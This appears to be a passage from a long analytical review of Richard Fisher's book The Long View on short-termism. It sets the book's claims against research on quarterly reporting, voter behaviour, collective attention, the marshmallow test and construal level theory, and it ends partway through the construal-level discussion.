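# Richard Fisher's The Long View (2023) and its case that societies neglect the future

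## What the book argues and how it is arranged

*The Long View: Why We Need to Transform How the World Sees Time* is a popular non-fiction book by the British science journalist Richard Fisher, which Wildfire, an imprint of Headline, published in March 2023. It is about short-termism, which means putting near-term gains ahead of longer-term consequences. Fisher argues that industrial societies have become so fixed on the present that they no longer notice the fixation, that its causes are both psychological and institutional, and that people can learn to think over longer spans.

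Fisher studied geology at Durham University, trained as a magazine journalist in London and became an editor, first at New Scientist and later at the BBC, where he ran the science and technology site BBC Future. He is now a senior editor at Aeon, a magazine of long essays, according to his website. The book grew out of a 2019 essay he wrote for BBC Future. According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, Fisher started from the thought that his daughter might live to see 2100 and called short-term thinking the biggest threat to civilisation. He then spent the 2019–20 academic year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a fellowship for science journalists. There he aimed to find out how short-termism became so pervasive and whether it is part of human nature or recent, according to Knight Science Journalism's *Meet Richard Fisher*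 (2020).

He eventually blamed both psychological biases and cultural pressures, and a good deal of the difficulty in judging the book comes from that answer.

### The argument in six steps

The most compact statement of the case comes from an essay for New Scientist, which Fisher (2023), in *Why we’re trapped in short-term thinking*, published in the same month as the book. It runs roughly like this:

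1. People can think far ahead. Psychologists call the ability to picture the past and the future "mental time travel". Fisher introduces it through Kent Cochrane, who lost it after a motorcycle crash in 1981. When a psychologist asked Cochrane what he would be doing the next day, his mind was blank.
2. Psychological biases pull people back to the present all the same. They prefer a reward now to a larger one later, they judge by whatever comes to mind most easily, and they are bad at noticing slow change.
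3. Modern institutions amplify those biases. Listed companies report every quarter, politicians face the next election, and news runs around the clock.
4. The result becomes so ordinary that people stop noticing it, which Fisher considers worse than plain short-termism.
5. Slow problems therefore go untended. His examples include climate change, biodiversity collapse and antibiotic resistance, and he adds income inequality and the risk of nuclear war.
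6. People can change how they see time. Individuals and cultures already differ in this, and researchers have shifted it in experiments.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Psychologists can test for a bias in a laboratory. To show that an institution amplifies the bias, researchers have to compare firms or governments that face different incentives. Showing that people can change requires trials, preferably ones that follow participants beyond a single session.

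The book's argument is probably weakest where it attributes the neglect of particular problems to biases and incentives. Some who resist action on climate change understand the long-term consequences well enough but expect somebody else to bear them. A longer view would not necessarily resolve that conflict of interest. Nuclear war also fits poorly in the list of neglected problems, since it is more a standing danger than a slow one, and states keep the weapons largely because of their rivals.

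The claim that nobody notices short-termism is also too strong. Fisher quotes Jean-Claude Juncker, a former president of the European Commission, who joked that politicians know what to do but not how to win re-election once they have done it, which suggests that at least some politicians have noticed. Fisher also says that researchers "from diverse fields" now regard short-termism as a significant problem. It would be more defensible to say that most people, most of the time, do not recognise how strongly their surroundings favour the present. That may well be true, but showing it requires evidence about what people are aware of, and evidence that they behave short-sightedly is not enough.

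### Fisher's vocabulary

Fisher deliberately gives names to most of the steps in this argument. He reasoned in his newsletter that people who lack words for the long term are less likely to think about it. The Good Men Project, an online magazine, reproduced several of the newsletter's definitions the week the book came out.

Fisher's central term is *time-blinkered*, which he defines as "unwitting, invisible short-termism" and also calls "temporal myopia". He contrasts it with being *present-minded*, which means deliberately attending to the present when it matters, either to deal with an emergency or to enjoy something. The difference is awareness, since the time horizon may be the same. A minister who drops everything to deal with a flood is present-minded, while one who never looks past this week's headlines, and doesn't realise it, is time-blinkered. Fisher places the things that compete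 for public attention on a spectrum from "fast fires", such as a coming election or a celebrity scandal, to "slow burns", such as growing inequality.

Fisher's word for the alternative is *long-minded*. A long-minded person considers both the lessons of the past and the future effects of present actions, and does not rank the future above the present. Fisher used to say "long-termist", and the Long Now Foundation referred to his newsletter as *The Long-termist's Field Guide*. He changed the word after a group of philosophers and philanthropists began using it for longtermism, a more specific doctrine that he does not hold.

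Fisher uses *timeview* to mean how a person or a culture sees its place in past, present and future. Everyone has one. He needs the term to be neutral because his case for change depends on there being a range of timeviews, of which the time-blinkered one, found in his own society, is only one.

The most important distinction for testing the book is between *temporal habits* and *temporal stresses*. Temporal habits are psychological biases that shape how people weigh the present and the future. One of Fisher's examples is salience bias, the tendency to give loud and urgent things too much weight, so that Elon Musk's tweets draw more attention than the gradual decline of biodiversity. Temporal stresses are outside incentives and deterrents that discourage long-term thinking. In his MIT profile, Fisher gave the example of a politician who knows that the world is moving towards renewable energy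 but represents coal-mining voters and has an election to win.

That politician's perception of time is sound, and curing every bias the politician has would probably not change the vote on coal, because the penalty for voting otherwise would remain. Fisher writes that people could mitigate any of the temporal habits by bringing them into the open, which is at least plausible for a bias. But a temporal stress persists after everyone has seen it, until someone changes the rule, the contract or the electoral calculation.

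Fisher doesn't say how much of the blame falls on the biases and how much on the stresses, and his emphasis shifts. In the New Scientist essay he starts with the biases, gives them "a major role", and says the incentives amplify them. *How to do mental time travel*, his later guide for the magazine Psyche, puts culture first and treats the biases as compounding it. When Ivan (2023), in *‘We human beings are just flashes of sunlight on a pond’*, asked him what had changed since the 1990s, he replied that there was no simple answer, and mentioned that some people blame neoliberal capitalism and others technology. This is honest but leaves a gap. If the biases are ancient and universal, they cannot by themselves explain why the present age should be worse than earlier ones, so that part of the thesis rests on the stresses.

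A few smaller terms recur. "Malignant heirlooms" are the harmful things one generation leaves to the next, such as plastics in the ocean and nuclear waste in the ground. "Temporal windows" are ordinary things that give a glimpse of very long spans of time, such as rock strata, starlight or the burial mounds in Richmond Park, near Fisher's home in London. Some of the mounds are more than 4,000 years old. Fisher borrows "timefulness", an acute awareness of how time has made the world, from the geologist Marcia Bjornerud. He takes "psychological distance", meaning how remote an event feels, from the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who argue that people think more abstractly about things that feel more remote. He therefore avoids the phrases "far future" and "distant future" and recommends "deep" or "long" instead.

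### The three parts and the closing chapter

The book largely follows the order of its argument. Part I, "Time-Blinkered", covers the causes of short-termism, including most of the temporal stresses. Fisher tells this history through brief scenes, from the theatre of the second century BC to the industrial revolution, when factories put more and more people on synchronised working hours. He then turns to business, politics and his own trade of journalism. He harshly criticises what he calls "capitalism's unforgiving immediacy", but he thinks reform can fix it and points to movements for "conscious" or "inclusive" capitalism.

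Part II, "A temporal state of mind", covers the psychology. Fisher begins with the human ability to remember the past and imagine the future, then describes the habits of thought that limit its use, including psychological distance and the way each generation accepts a deteriorating environment as normal. He also considers whether the language people speak affects how they treat the future. He does not think human nature makes short-termism inevitable, and he cites communities outside the industrial West as evidence that people can live differently.

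In Part III, "The long view", Fisher collects alternatives to short-term thinking from science, religion, indigenous tradition, moral philosophy and art. He distinguishes two religious timeviews. In the "continuity timeview", believers hand a practice down from one generation to the next, and in the "transcendental timeview", they look towards eternity. In an article for the Intergenerational Foundation, a British charity, Fisher illustrates continuity with the Jingu shrine in Japan, which he says Shinto worshippers have been rebuilding for more than 1,300 years. The artists include David Nash, who made *Ash Dome* out of living trees, and Katie Paterson, whose *Future Library* in Oslo gathers manuscripts that nobody will read until 2114.

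The closing chapter (pages 285–297) sets out nine benefits of a longer perspective. Fisher describes the society he hopes for, a "deep civilisation", as the opposite of a time-blinkered one. In an extract published in the online magazine Big Think, he links this to "existential hope", the idea that radical turns for the better are possible if people commit to bringing them about. He means preparing so that people don't miss chances for a better world, and he insists that this is not a vision of utopia.

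The economist Tyler Cowen called the book "sprawling in its coverage, but clear throughout", a line Fisher reprints on his website. The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, praised it as thoroughly researched and well told. One otherwise admiring academic reviewer complained that the amount of detail tempts readers to skim concepts and case studies, and that Fisher often mentions psychological and economic terms only in passing. Because the book moves quickly from a shrine to a laboratory to a boardroom, a single small experiment can seem almost as well supported as a finding that many teams have repeated. Fisher does hedge in places. In the New Scientist essay he calls the evidence on language "tentative", and he concedes that a well-known survey of national cultures may deal in stereotypes.

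### Fisher's disagreement with longtermism

Longtermism is the ethical view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. It developed within effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort. In the book, Fisher presents longtermism as one long view among several, mainly through the philosopher William MacAskill, and finds merit in many of its principles. He explains his disagreement more fully in an essay for Vox, Fisher (2023), *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it*.

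Fisher summarises the longtermist case as starting from three premises: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and people alive now can make their lives better or worse. Each is hard to reject outright, but problems arise when someone combines them in a calculation. Fisher cites a figure of more than 100 trillion possible future people, about 12,500 for each of the 8 billion alive today. On a simple count, a project with a one-in-a-million chance of securing those 100 trillion lives has an expected value of 100 million lives, a hundred times that of a project certain to save a million people this year. Critics fear that such reasoning could excuse neglect of the living or justify fanatical acts to remove tiny risks in the remote future. Fisher reports that this worry has been called "mathematical blackmail".

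Fisher's own objection is that longtermists set up an apparent contest between present and future people, in which anyone who declines to join one side must belong to the other. He declines both labels. He bases the duty to future people on a relationship between generations rather than a calculation. He takes this idea from the politician and writer Edmund Burke, who in 1790 described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. On this view, people owe something to their successors because they have received something from their predecessors. Fisher finds the same thought in the Seventh Generation principle of the Iroquois Confederacy and in an 1866 speech by John Stuart Mill, who told Parliament that the world is lent to each generation, not given. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner had proposed a "Burkean longtermism". Fisher instead treats the duty to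 posterity as the old idea and longtermism as a modern variant of it.

In a 2020 interview for the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*, Fisher called it "deeply difficult" to say what people owe to strangers in the future, and said he was still wrestling with how far people are responsible for the harm they leave behind. By 2023 he had concluded that the best legacy is choice. He argues that nobody can predict what later generations will need or value, just as nobody a century ago could have predicted today's needs, so the living should aim to leave a sustainable world in which their successors can decide for themselves.

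Longtermists have a decent reply, which Fisher gives himself. Weaker versions of longtermism require much less than critics suppose, since they make the long-term future *a* priority and not *the* priority. Much of what longtermists spend money on, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, also protects people alive now. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) argue that the standard case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual action, so the long-term future becomes a key priority when people build or reshape institutions. Fisher could accept most of that, but he and the longtermists would still differ on the source of the duty. This difference matters mainly in extreme cases, where longtermists count enormous numbers of possible people and Burke's partnership gives no number.

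Fisher discloses in the same essay that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, supported the book with two career-development grants, paid directly to his research assistant and his international publicist. He still criticised the movement's best-known doctrine, though a sceptic could fairly add that he and the funder share the broader premise that societies pay too little attention to the long term.

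Fisher's position avoids the trade-off between present and future in some cases. At a *Future Library* ceremony in 2022, he met nobody who regarded the project as a sacrifice, because the people there found meaning in taking part. But a grove of trees and a room of manuscripts cost little, and the trade-off remains in another of his examples. The researcher Cecil Abungu told him about young Meru men in Kenya who raided a neighbouring community's cattle each year and left some animals behind, so that the next generation could win the same status by raiding. Fisher presents this as concern for future people, and it is, but the raiders gave up cattle they could have taken.

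Fisher's diagnosis of climate change also presupposes that the long view sometimes requires sacrifice. In the New Scientist essay he blames inaction on an unwillingness to make "small sacrifices today". Three years earlier, in his Knight Science Journalism profile, he said that society had not worked out how much sacrifice it would bear for future generations. He does not answer that question in the Vox essay, where he says that he is a writer and not a philosopher. He suggests that others explore "temporal virtues" such as temperance and humility, borrowing from the branch of ethics that asks what a person of good character would do.

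Leaving people choices is a useful rule when a loss would be permanent. It is a strong reason not to let a species die out for a short-term gain, for instance. It helps much less when a city treasurer can afford either a sea wall that will matter in sixty years or a clinic that would open next spring, because the wall protects the options of people not yet born and the clinic protects those of patients who may otherwise have few left. A longtermist would try to estimate the numbers on each side, despite the hazards of doing so. Fisher gives the treasurer good reasons to care about both groups but no way to divide the budget between them.

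## The historical and institutional evidence: business, politics and media

The historical part of Fisher's case contrasts medieval builders with the present-day West. *Stop All the Clocks*, Foster's review of the book, illustrates the contrast with Wells Cathedral in the west of England, built from around 1175 to 1490. The builders knew they would never see the future they were working for. Fisher cites the French historian François Hartog, who argues that the West has entered "presentism", in which people live under "the tyranny of the instant" and hardly anything but the present seems to exist.

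Wells Cathedral shows that people can begin work they won't live to see finished, which supports Fisher's view that short-termism is not inevitable. But it can't show that most people in 1200 looked further ahead than most people do now, because little evidence of the failures survives. Siena began a huge enlargement of its cathedral in 1339 and gave up after the Black Death. That project is remembered because some of its walls still stand, but most abandoned schemes left less evidence, and the everyday short-sightedness of medieval landlords left almost none. Modern societies also build for the very long term. Finland, for example, has dug a repository meant to isolate nuclear waste for 100,000 years.

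The book's own history also doesn't show a steady decline in long-term thinking. In Foster's summary, daily life outside the medieval church was mostly cyclical, and people began to imagine a future different from the past only around the seventeenth century. Medieval masons could plan for later centuries partly because they expected those centuries to resemble their own.

### Quarterly reporting

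Fisher's main example from business is quarterly reporting, in which listed companies publish their results every three months. He writes that the New York Stock Exchange asked for such updates early in the twentieth century and that 63 per cent of firms had complied by 1931. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017), the strongest study on his side, reports that the exchange required newly listed companies to publish quarterly reports from 1923, and that about 90 per cent of its active domestic companies did so by the mid-1950s. Smaller exchanges resisted quarterly reporting until 1962 because they feared that firms would leave. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970.

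These dates make it hard to blame quarterly reporting for a recent change. In his interview with Ivan, Fisher discussed a presentism that set in during the 1990s, but most big American companies had by then been reporting quarterly for at least forty years. John Maynard Keynes was already complaining about impatient investors in 1936, and Warren Buffett wrote in 1969 that the market was becoming more short-term. If the harm has grown since then, something else must have changed, such as how long investors hold their shares or how readily boards dismiss chief executives.

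Fisher quotes the accounting scholar Arthur Kraft as "confident" that firms cut investment when they have to report more often. He says Kraft blames "discipline", meaning that the market punishes leaders who take a long-term view, and "myopia", meaning that leaders make short-term decisions in advance to please investors. Kraft's paper uses "discipline" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean that frequent reports stop managers from spending on projects that should never have gone ahead. In that case, a fall in investment would be good. Much of the paper is about distinguishing this benign explanation from the harmful one, but someone who read only Fisher's version wouldn't know there was a benign explanation to rule out.

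The harmful explanation is that managers pass up good investments to protect the share price. Suppose a manager could build a plant that would reduce profits for four years before paying off. Investors see the lower profits but can't tell a good plant from a bad one, so the share price falls. A manager who fears a takeover, a smaller bonus or being fired therefore doesn't build it. More frequent reports make this worse, because each covers a period too short for the benefits to show up. Investors come to expect managers to underinvest and mark the shares down accordingly. No manager can avoid this by investing more alone, and Kraft and his co-authors compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

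The managers face a nearly pure example of a temporal stress. Like Fisher's politician with coal-mining voters, they know what they ought to do but would suffer for doing it.

To test the theory, Kraft and colleagues used the uneven spread of the American rules between 1950 and 1970. They identified 545 cases in which the SEC or the American Stock Exchange had pushed a firm into reporting more often. They paired each firm with one of similar size in the same broad industry that already reported quarterly, and followed both for up to five years before and after the change. Subtracting the change in investment at the quarterly reporter from the change at the firm that switched removes the effect of general business conditions.

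Firms that had to report more often cut their yearly investment in fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, by 1.5 to 1.9 per cent of total assets, depending on the measure. The average firm in the wider sample had yearly capital spending of 8.6 per cent of assets, so the larger figure means a cut of roughly a fifth. These firms had been investing more than their partners before the change, but the gap then closed and stayed closed for at least five years.

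Other results point to myopia. Sales growth and returns on assets both fell, whereas firms that had merely stopped wasting money should have become more productive. The cuts came mainly in industries where investment takes longer to pay off, and short-lived assets such as inventories showed no comparable fall. It is hard to think of another explanation for all of these results, though firms in declining markets might show some of them.

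The study covers an economy of more than half a century ago, when investors and executive pay were different. It also measures only fixed assets, because figures for research and development (R&D) were missing for over 80 per cent of the sample. Fisher's claim that quarterly reporting goes with lower R&D spending and fewer patents therefore needs other support. Some comes from a later study that Kraft co-wrote. Armstrong (2020), in *Higher frequency of financial reporting hinders corporate innovation*, summarised it as showing that more regular filing pushes managers towards quick gains and away from investment in innovation.

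### What happened when Britain tried it

Britain required firms to report more frequently from 2007 until 2014, so researchers could study the effects of both introducing and removing the rule. In *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019) compared firms that the rule forced to start with firms that had already been reporting quarterly by choice. They found no detectable difference in capital spending, the stock of plant and equipment, R&D or intangible assets, even among biotechnology and oil firms, where investments are slow to pay off and the theory predicts the most damage.

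Removing the rule also had little effect. By October 2016 only 45 firms, 9 per cent of the sample, had stopped reporting quarterly. They did not invest more than before, and they lost some analyst coverage. But the investment test compared only 2015 with 2014 for a few dozen firms, so it would probably have missed anything short of a large increase.

Replying to an earlier version of this work, Kraft and his co-authors argued that the British rule was much weaker than the American one. It required only a general description of the firm's position, which most firms gave in prose. The share of firms publishing both sales and earnings each quarter fell from 16 per cent in 2005 to 8 per cent in 2010. A paragraph about "trading conditions" is unlikely to worry a manager as much as a bad profit figure. Nallareddy and colleagues found no effect even among the firms that published figures, but there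 were too few of these firms to settle the matter.

Both results could be right. Compulsory quarterly accounts probably did reduce investment at mid-century American firms, while a loose British rule had little effect. But the British case weakens the hope that repeal would bring the investment back, since most firms kept reporting quarterly after the rule was dropped. Practitioners told the researchers that the internal systems already existed and that investors might take silence as a sign of trouble.

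Mark Roe, a Harvard law professor, makes a broader challenge in *Missing the Target* (2022). He argues that if impatient stock markets were seriously damaging the economy, the damage should be visible in economy-wide totals, with R&D falling. In the United States, corporate R&D has instead been rising. Investors have also put enormous values on technology companies, such as Amazon, whose profits lay years ahead. Roe's argument can hold even if some firms cut good projects, since other firms or private investors can take them up. It is a strong reply to the claim that business as a whole has become more short-termist, but a weaker one to the narrower finding about reporting rules, because R&D might have risen faster without those rules.

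Roe also thinks people blame short-termism for harms, such as pollution, that companies leave others to bear. The same conflict of interest arises over climate change.

The United States may soon provide a new test, since in May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly. The Daily Upside's *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?* noted that the agency cited reduced short-termism as a possible benefit. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) put the number of public comments above 200,000 and cited a tracker at Ohio State University that classed 99 per cent as opposed. Mass letter-writing is a poor guide to general opinion, but a CFA Institute survey of nearly 4,000 investment professionals, reported in Governance Intelligence's *10-Q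 reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins*, also found 62 per cent opposed. They worried mostly about losing information and being unable to compare companies.

The SEC's plan to let companies report semiannually was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported a group of professors' view that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. The commissioners must vote again before the plan can take effect, according to Accounting Today's *SEC semiannual reporting proposal clears White House review*. Even if they approve it, it may produce little useful evidence, because companies could choose whether to switch. Those that switched would differ from those that didn't, and if Britain is a guide, few might switch.

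### Targets and taxi drivers

Fisher extends the argument from quarterly results to targets in general. He borrows the historian Jerry Muller's term "metric fixation" and his example of heart specialists in New York, many of whom stopped operating on the sickest patients after New York published scorecards on them. The doctors were protecting their scores at the expense of patients who needed help straight away, so the example isn't clearly about neglecting the future.

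The taxi example fits better. Fisher told Ivan that cabs are hard to find in New York when it rains because drivers have a daily earnings target, reach it early on a busy wet day and go home. If so, their short-sightedness loses them money, since they could earn more for the same hours by working longer on good days and stopping early on bad ones. The idea comes from a 1997 study by the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues, who found that New York drivers worked fewer hours on days when hourly earnings were higher.

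Henry Farber, an economist at Princeton, re-examined the question in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015), using records of every trip in the city's cabs from 2009 to 2013. He found instead that drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, whether or not they had expected a good day, and that few behaved much like target-earners. New drivers who were poor at adjusting their hours to earnings were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed improved with experience. Rain didn't noticeably raise hourly earnings, so it wouldn't have brought drivers to a daily earnings target much sooner.

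Economists have continued to debate how taxi drivers decide when to stop work. Neil Thakral and Linh Tô (2021), using New York taxi trip data from 2013, found that drivers are somewhat more likely to stop after earning a lot in the last few hours. That is consistent with some kind of reference point, but not with the fixed daily target in Fisher's anecdote. The example was out of date when he used it, and the book's case would lose little without it. Bad targets can distort behaviour, but whether they shorten people's time horizons depends on the target, and a ten-year target might lengthen them.

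### Elections

Fisher's main political example is David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director. In the early 1980s Stockman declined to back a reform of Social Security, the US state pension, that would have worked over many years, and preferred quick cuts. He told reporters that he wouldn't spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in 2010". Fisher reasons that politicians suffer politically for such reforms while a successor gets the benefit. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Book Review*, the book argues that voters enforce this because they are often eager to replace leaders who have brought them no short-term benefit.

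The same administration later did act on a long-term problem. In 1983 Congress passed, and Reagan signed, a Social Security law that raised the full pension age from 65 to 67. The increase began to affect people only around the turn of the century and took more than two decades to phase in. The administration acted because the pension fund was about to run short of money, which suggests that politicians can make long-term policy when a near-term deadline forces them to, but also that they may wait for the deadline.

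The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra provide better evidence on voters in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They compared US counties over several presidential elections to see how federal disaster spending was related to the vote for the president's party. Voters rewarded relief spending after a disaster but gave no detectable reward for spending on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage. Incumbents who want votes therefore have good reason to spend on relief rather than preparation.

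This measures Fisher's electoral incentive about as directly as possible, but it doesn't show what the voters were thinking. They might care little about the future, or they might equally never have heard of the preparedness grants, since local news covers a cheque after a hurricane but not a reinforced culvert.

Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tried to separate such motives in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012). Their survey experiment varied how soon a policy's benefits would arrive. Support dropped when the benefits came later, as Fisher would predict, but Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that impatience itself was the reason. Much of the drop came from people being less sure that a distant benefit would follow from the policy, or that later politicians would keep the promise.

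That finding should change what a reformer does. If voters are impatient, someone has to persuade them to care more about 2050. But voters who doubt the promise may already care about 2050 and have sensible reasons not to hand over money today, given how often governments raid funds and reverse policies. Reformers would then need a commitment that a later government would struggle to break. It is misleading to call this distrust "short-termism", though Fisher's general point still holds, since elected politicians do face weak rewards for long-term policy.

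None of this shows that politics is getting worse. Members of the US House of Representatives have faced election every two years since the eighteenth century, so the length of the cycle can't explain a recent decline. Fisher adds that populism thrives in an age of social media and round-the-clock news. That could explain a recent decline, but neither of these voter studies compares one era with another.

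### News and social media

Fisher, himself a journalist, complains that news favours recent events over slow trends, good and bad. He told Ivan that falling global poverty is a good trend that goes largely unreported. He also described looking up the BBC News page from ten years earlier and asking how many of its stories had any long-term impact or "truly mattered today". He gave no count, though most people who repeated the exercise would probably come away with the same impression. Most stories in a 1923 newspaper would also fail this test, so it doesn't show that journalism has become more short-sighted. To show that, someone would have to score old and new front pages by the same rule.

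The closest thing to a measurement over time concerns public attention more than news content. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tracked how quickly popular topics rise and fall. On Twitter, a hashtag that reached the daily top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. The researchers found a similar acceleration over much longer periods in phrases from books and in cinema ticket sales. They explained it with a simple model in which people produce more and more content while total attention stays the same, so each topic uses up its share faster and gives way to the next.

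This is the best evidence in any of the three domains that something has sped up. But Wikipedia and scientific papers didn't show the acceleration, and the researchers suggested that the pattern may differ between places people go for knowledge and places they go for news and entertainment. The Twitter data also stop in 2016, well before short-video feeds took over much of social media.

How much this helps Fisher depends on whether faster turnover among popular topics means less concern for the future, which the study doesn't test. A hashtag about a heatwave may vanish overnight, and a different one about the same warming climate may replace it a week later. Governments and firms could also go on planning as far ahead as before, even as public attention moved more quickly between topics. To test the link, researchers would need to follow the same issues over decades and check whether faster-moving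 coverage led to shorter-sighted decisions.

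## The psychological evidence: experiments and surveys on "temporal habits"

Fisher argues that quarterly reports and elections do so much harm because people already lean towards the present. He groups five such tendencies together as temporal habits, but only present bias is strictly a preference for having things sooner. The other four concern what people notice, remember or picture, and someone could have them all while caring a great deal about the future.

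### The five habits

*Present bias* is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available now. Psychologists often describe it with the formula V = A / (1 + kD), which Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025) also use in *Language and economic behaviour*. Here A is a sum of money, D is the delay before it arrives, V is how much that sum seems worth today, and k is higher for more impatient people.

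Suppose a woman whose k is 0.25 per month can have £100 today or £120 in a month. The £120 seems worth 120 ÷ 1.25, or £96, so she takes the £100. If both sums are delayed by a year, the £100 seems worth 100 ÷ 4, or £25, and the £120 seems worth 120 ÷ 4.25, or about £28, so she prefers to wait for the £120. But when the year is up and the £100 is available immediately, she will change her mind and take it.

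Impatience alone would not produce this reversal. A man who knocks a fifth off a sum for every month of delay values the £120 at £96, so he also takes the £100 today. He makes the same choice when both sums are a year further off, because both shrink in the same proportion. He is consistent, and he may have good reasons to be impatient, such as rent due on Friday. The reversal, unlike his impatience, looks like a mistake, but most of the studies Fisher cites measure patience without testing for reversals.

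The *availability heuristic* is a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely or serious something is by how easily examples come to mind. Fisher gives the example of someone who stops worrying about global warming because this winter is cold. But the shortcut can also lead people to prepare for the future. Homeowners tend to buy flood insurance just after a flood, when the memory is fresh, and let it lapse after some dry years. Availability makes their concern for the future erratic, though not necessarily weak.

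*Salience bias* works through attention rather than memory. People will answer a buzzing phone before they finish and sign a will, although the will matters more. Fisher told Ivan that people who read only bad news will conclude that the world is getting worse, whatever the long-term trends.

*Shifting baseline syndrome* is the tendency of each generation to treat the world it grew up in as normal. Older people remember windscreens covered in dead insects after a long drive, while children don't know that insects were once so abundant. Fisher observes that the syndrome also hides improvements, because people take inherited moral and technological progress for granted. The problem is mostly a lack of information. A young angler may care about the river and still set too low a target for restoring it, and old catch records would probably help more than advice to be patient.

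*Psychological distance* makes a remote event feel less real than a near one. People picture next summer's holiday as days on the beach, but the week before they leave, they think about passports and lost chargers. Fisher relies on a particular theory to explain this, and that theory has since come into serious doubt.

### Waiting for a second treat

Fisher's evidence on patience comes mainly from the marshmallow test. In the test, an adult offers a small child one treat now or two later, then leaves the child alone with the single treat.

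In *Waiting for the Second Treat* (2017), Bettina Lamm, a psychologist at Osnabrück University, and her colleagues gave a version of the marshmallow test to 125 middle-class German four-year-olds and 76 children from Nso farming families in rural Cameroon. Each child had to wait ten minutes without eating a treat, which was a lollipop or a chocolate bar for the German children and a puff-puff, a kind of doughnut, for the Nso children. Fifty-three of the Nso children, or nearly 70 per cent, managed to wait, according to *Science News*' "African farmers' kids conquer the marshmallow test". *The Psychologist* put the German figure at under 30 per cent.

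Fisher reads this as evidence that upbringing shapes patience. Such a large gap between four-year-olds is hard to reconcile with a fixed human level of self-control, and Lamm's team also linked the gap to what the mothers wanted to teach their children and how they behaved with them. But the researchers couldn't assign children to cultures at random, so it is hard to know what the Nso children had learned.

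The Nso children may have waited because they had learned to trust adults. The psychologist Celeste Kidd suggested to NPR (2017) that Nso parents are strict and consistent, so their children expect a promised treat to arrive. In a 2013 experiment with 28 American children, Kidd and two colleagues had an adult keep or break a promise about art materials before offering the marshmallows. The children waited about twelve minutes on average for the reliable adult and three for the unreliable one. Eating the first marshmallow is a sensible choice for a child who doubts that there will be a second. The Nso children may also have been more obedient, and waiting because an adult expects it has little to do with taking a long view.

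The "green shirt" study, *Group Influences on Engaging Self-Control* (2018), comes closer to identifying a cause. Doebel and Munakata gave American children aged three to five a green T-shirt and told them they belonged to the green group. Some children heard that the green group had waited for two marshmallows and the orange group had not, while others heard the opposite. The experimenter then left the room for up to fifteen minutes.

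In the first experiment, with 90 children, the median wait was the full 15 minutes when the green group had supposedly waited and about 9.5 minutes when it had not. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07). A second experiment, with 87 children, gave a clearer result, with medians of about 15 and 6 minutes (p = .015). Children who thought their group had waited also tended to prefer unfamiliar children who waited, choosing them 74 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent in the other condition. So the children seem to have come to value waiting as well as copying their group's behaviour, at least in the short term.

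Oddly, the children in the first experiment who heard nothing about either group's behaviour waited a median of only three minutes, less than the children whose own group had supposedly given in. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and samples this small are noisy. Almost all the children were white and had a parent with a degree, but *Group Influences on Children's Delay of Gratification*, by Munakata, Yanaoka and colleagues, later extended the finding to 106 Japanese preschoolers.

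Because Doebel and Munakata assigned children to the conditions at random, their study supports Fisher better than the comparison between Germany and Cameroon does. Patience appears to be partly learned, or at least to respond to what a child believes other people do. Neither study measures concern for anyone else's future, since the children wait a quarter of an hour for a treat they will eat themselves.

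The test also predicts less about later life than its fame suggests. Tyler Watts and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (2018), followed more than 900 American children and found that how long a child waited at age four was only modestly related to school achievement at fifteen. Most of that link disappeared once they controlled for family background and early ability.

### Does a distant future seem more abstract?

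Liberman and Trope's construal level theory holds that remote events seem more abstract. An event can be remote because it is distant in time or space, involves people unlike oneself, or is unlikely to happen. A year before a friend's wedding, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

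Fisher adds that people therefore care less about what happens in a "far" future. He illustrates this with an example borrowed from Liberman and Trope, Bruegel's painting of the fall of Icarus, in which a farmer in the foreground goes on ploughing while Icarus drowns in the background.

Liberman and Trope tested the basic idea in 1998 with 32 participants, who imagined doing 19 everyday things either tomorrow or next year. For each one they chose between a concrete description and an abstract one. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations. This large effect would mean that the average person in the "next year" group gave more abstract answers than about 82 per cent of the "tomorrow" group.

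Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment as part of a project involving 78 laboratories and 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Of these, 2,941 took the test about time. The "next year" group chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 and the "tomorrow" group chose 9.09, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. This means the average person in the "next year" group would give more abstract answers than about 53 per cent of the "tomorrow" group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Distance in space and low probability had no detectable effect. Imagining a dissimilar person made answers less abstract, but only because the abstract descriptions sounded more flattering and participants favoured people like themselves.

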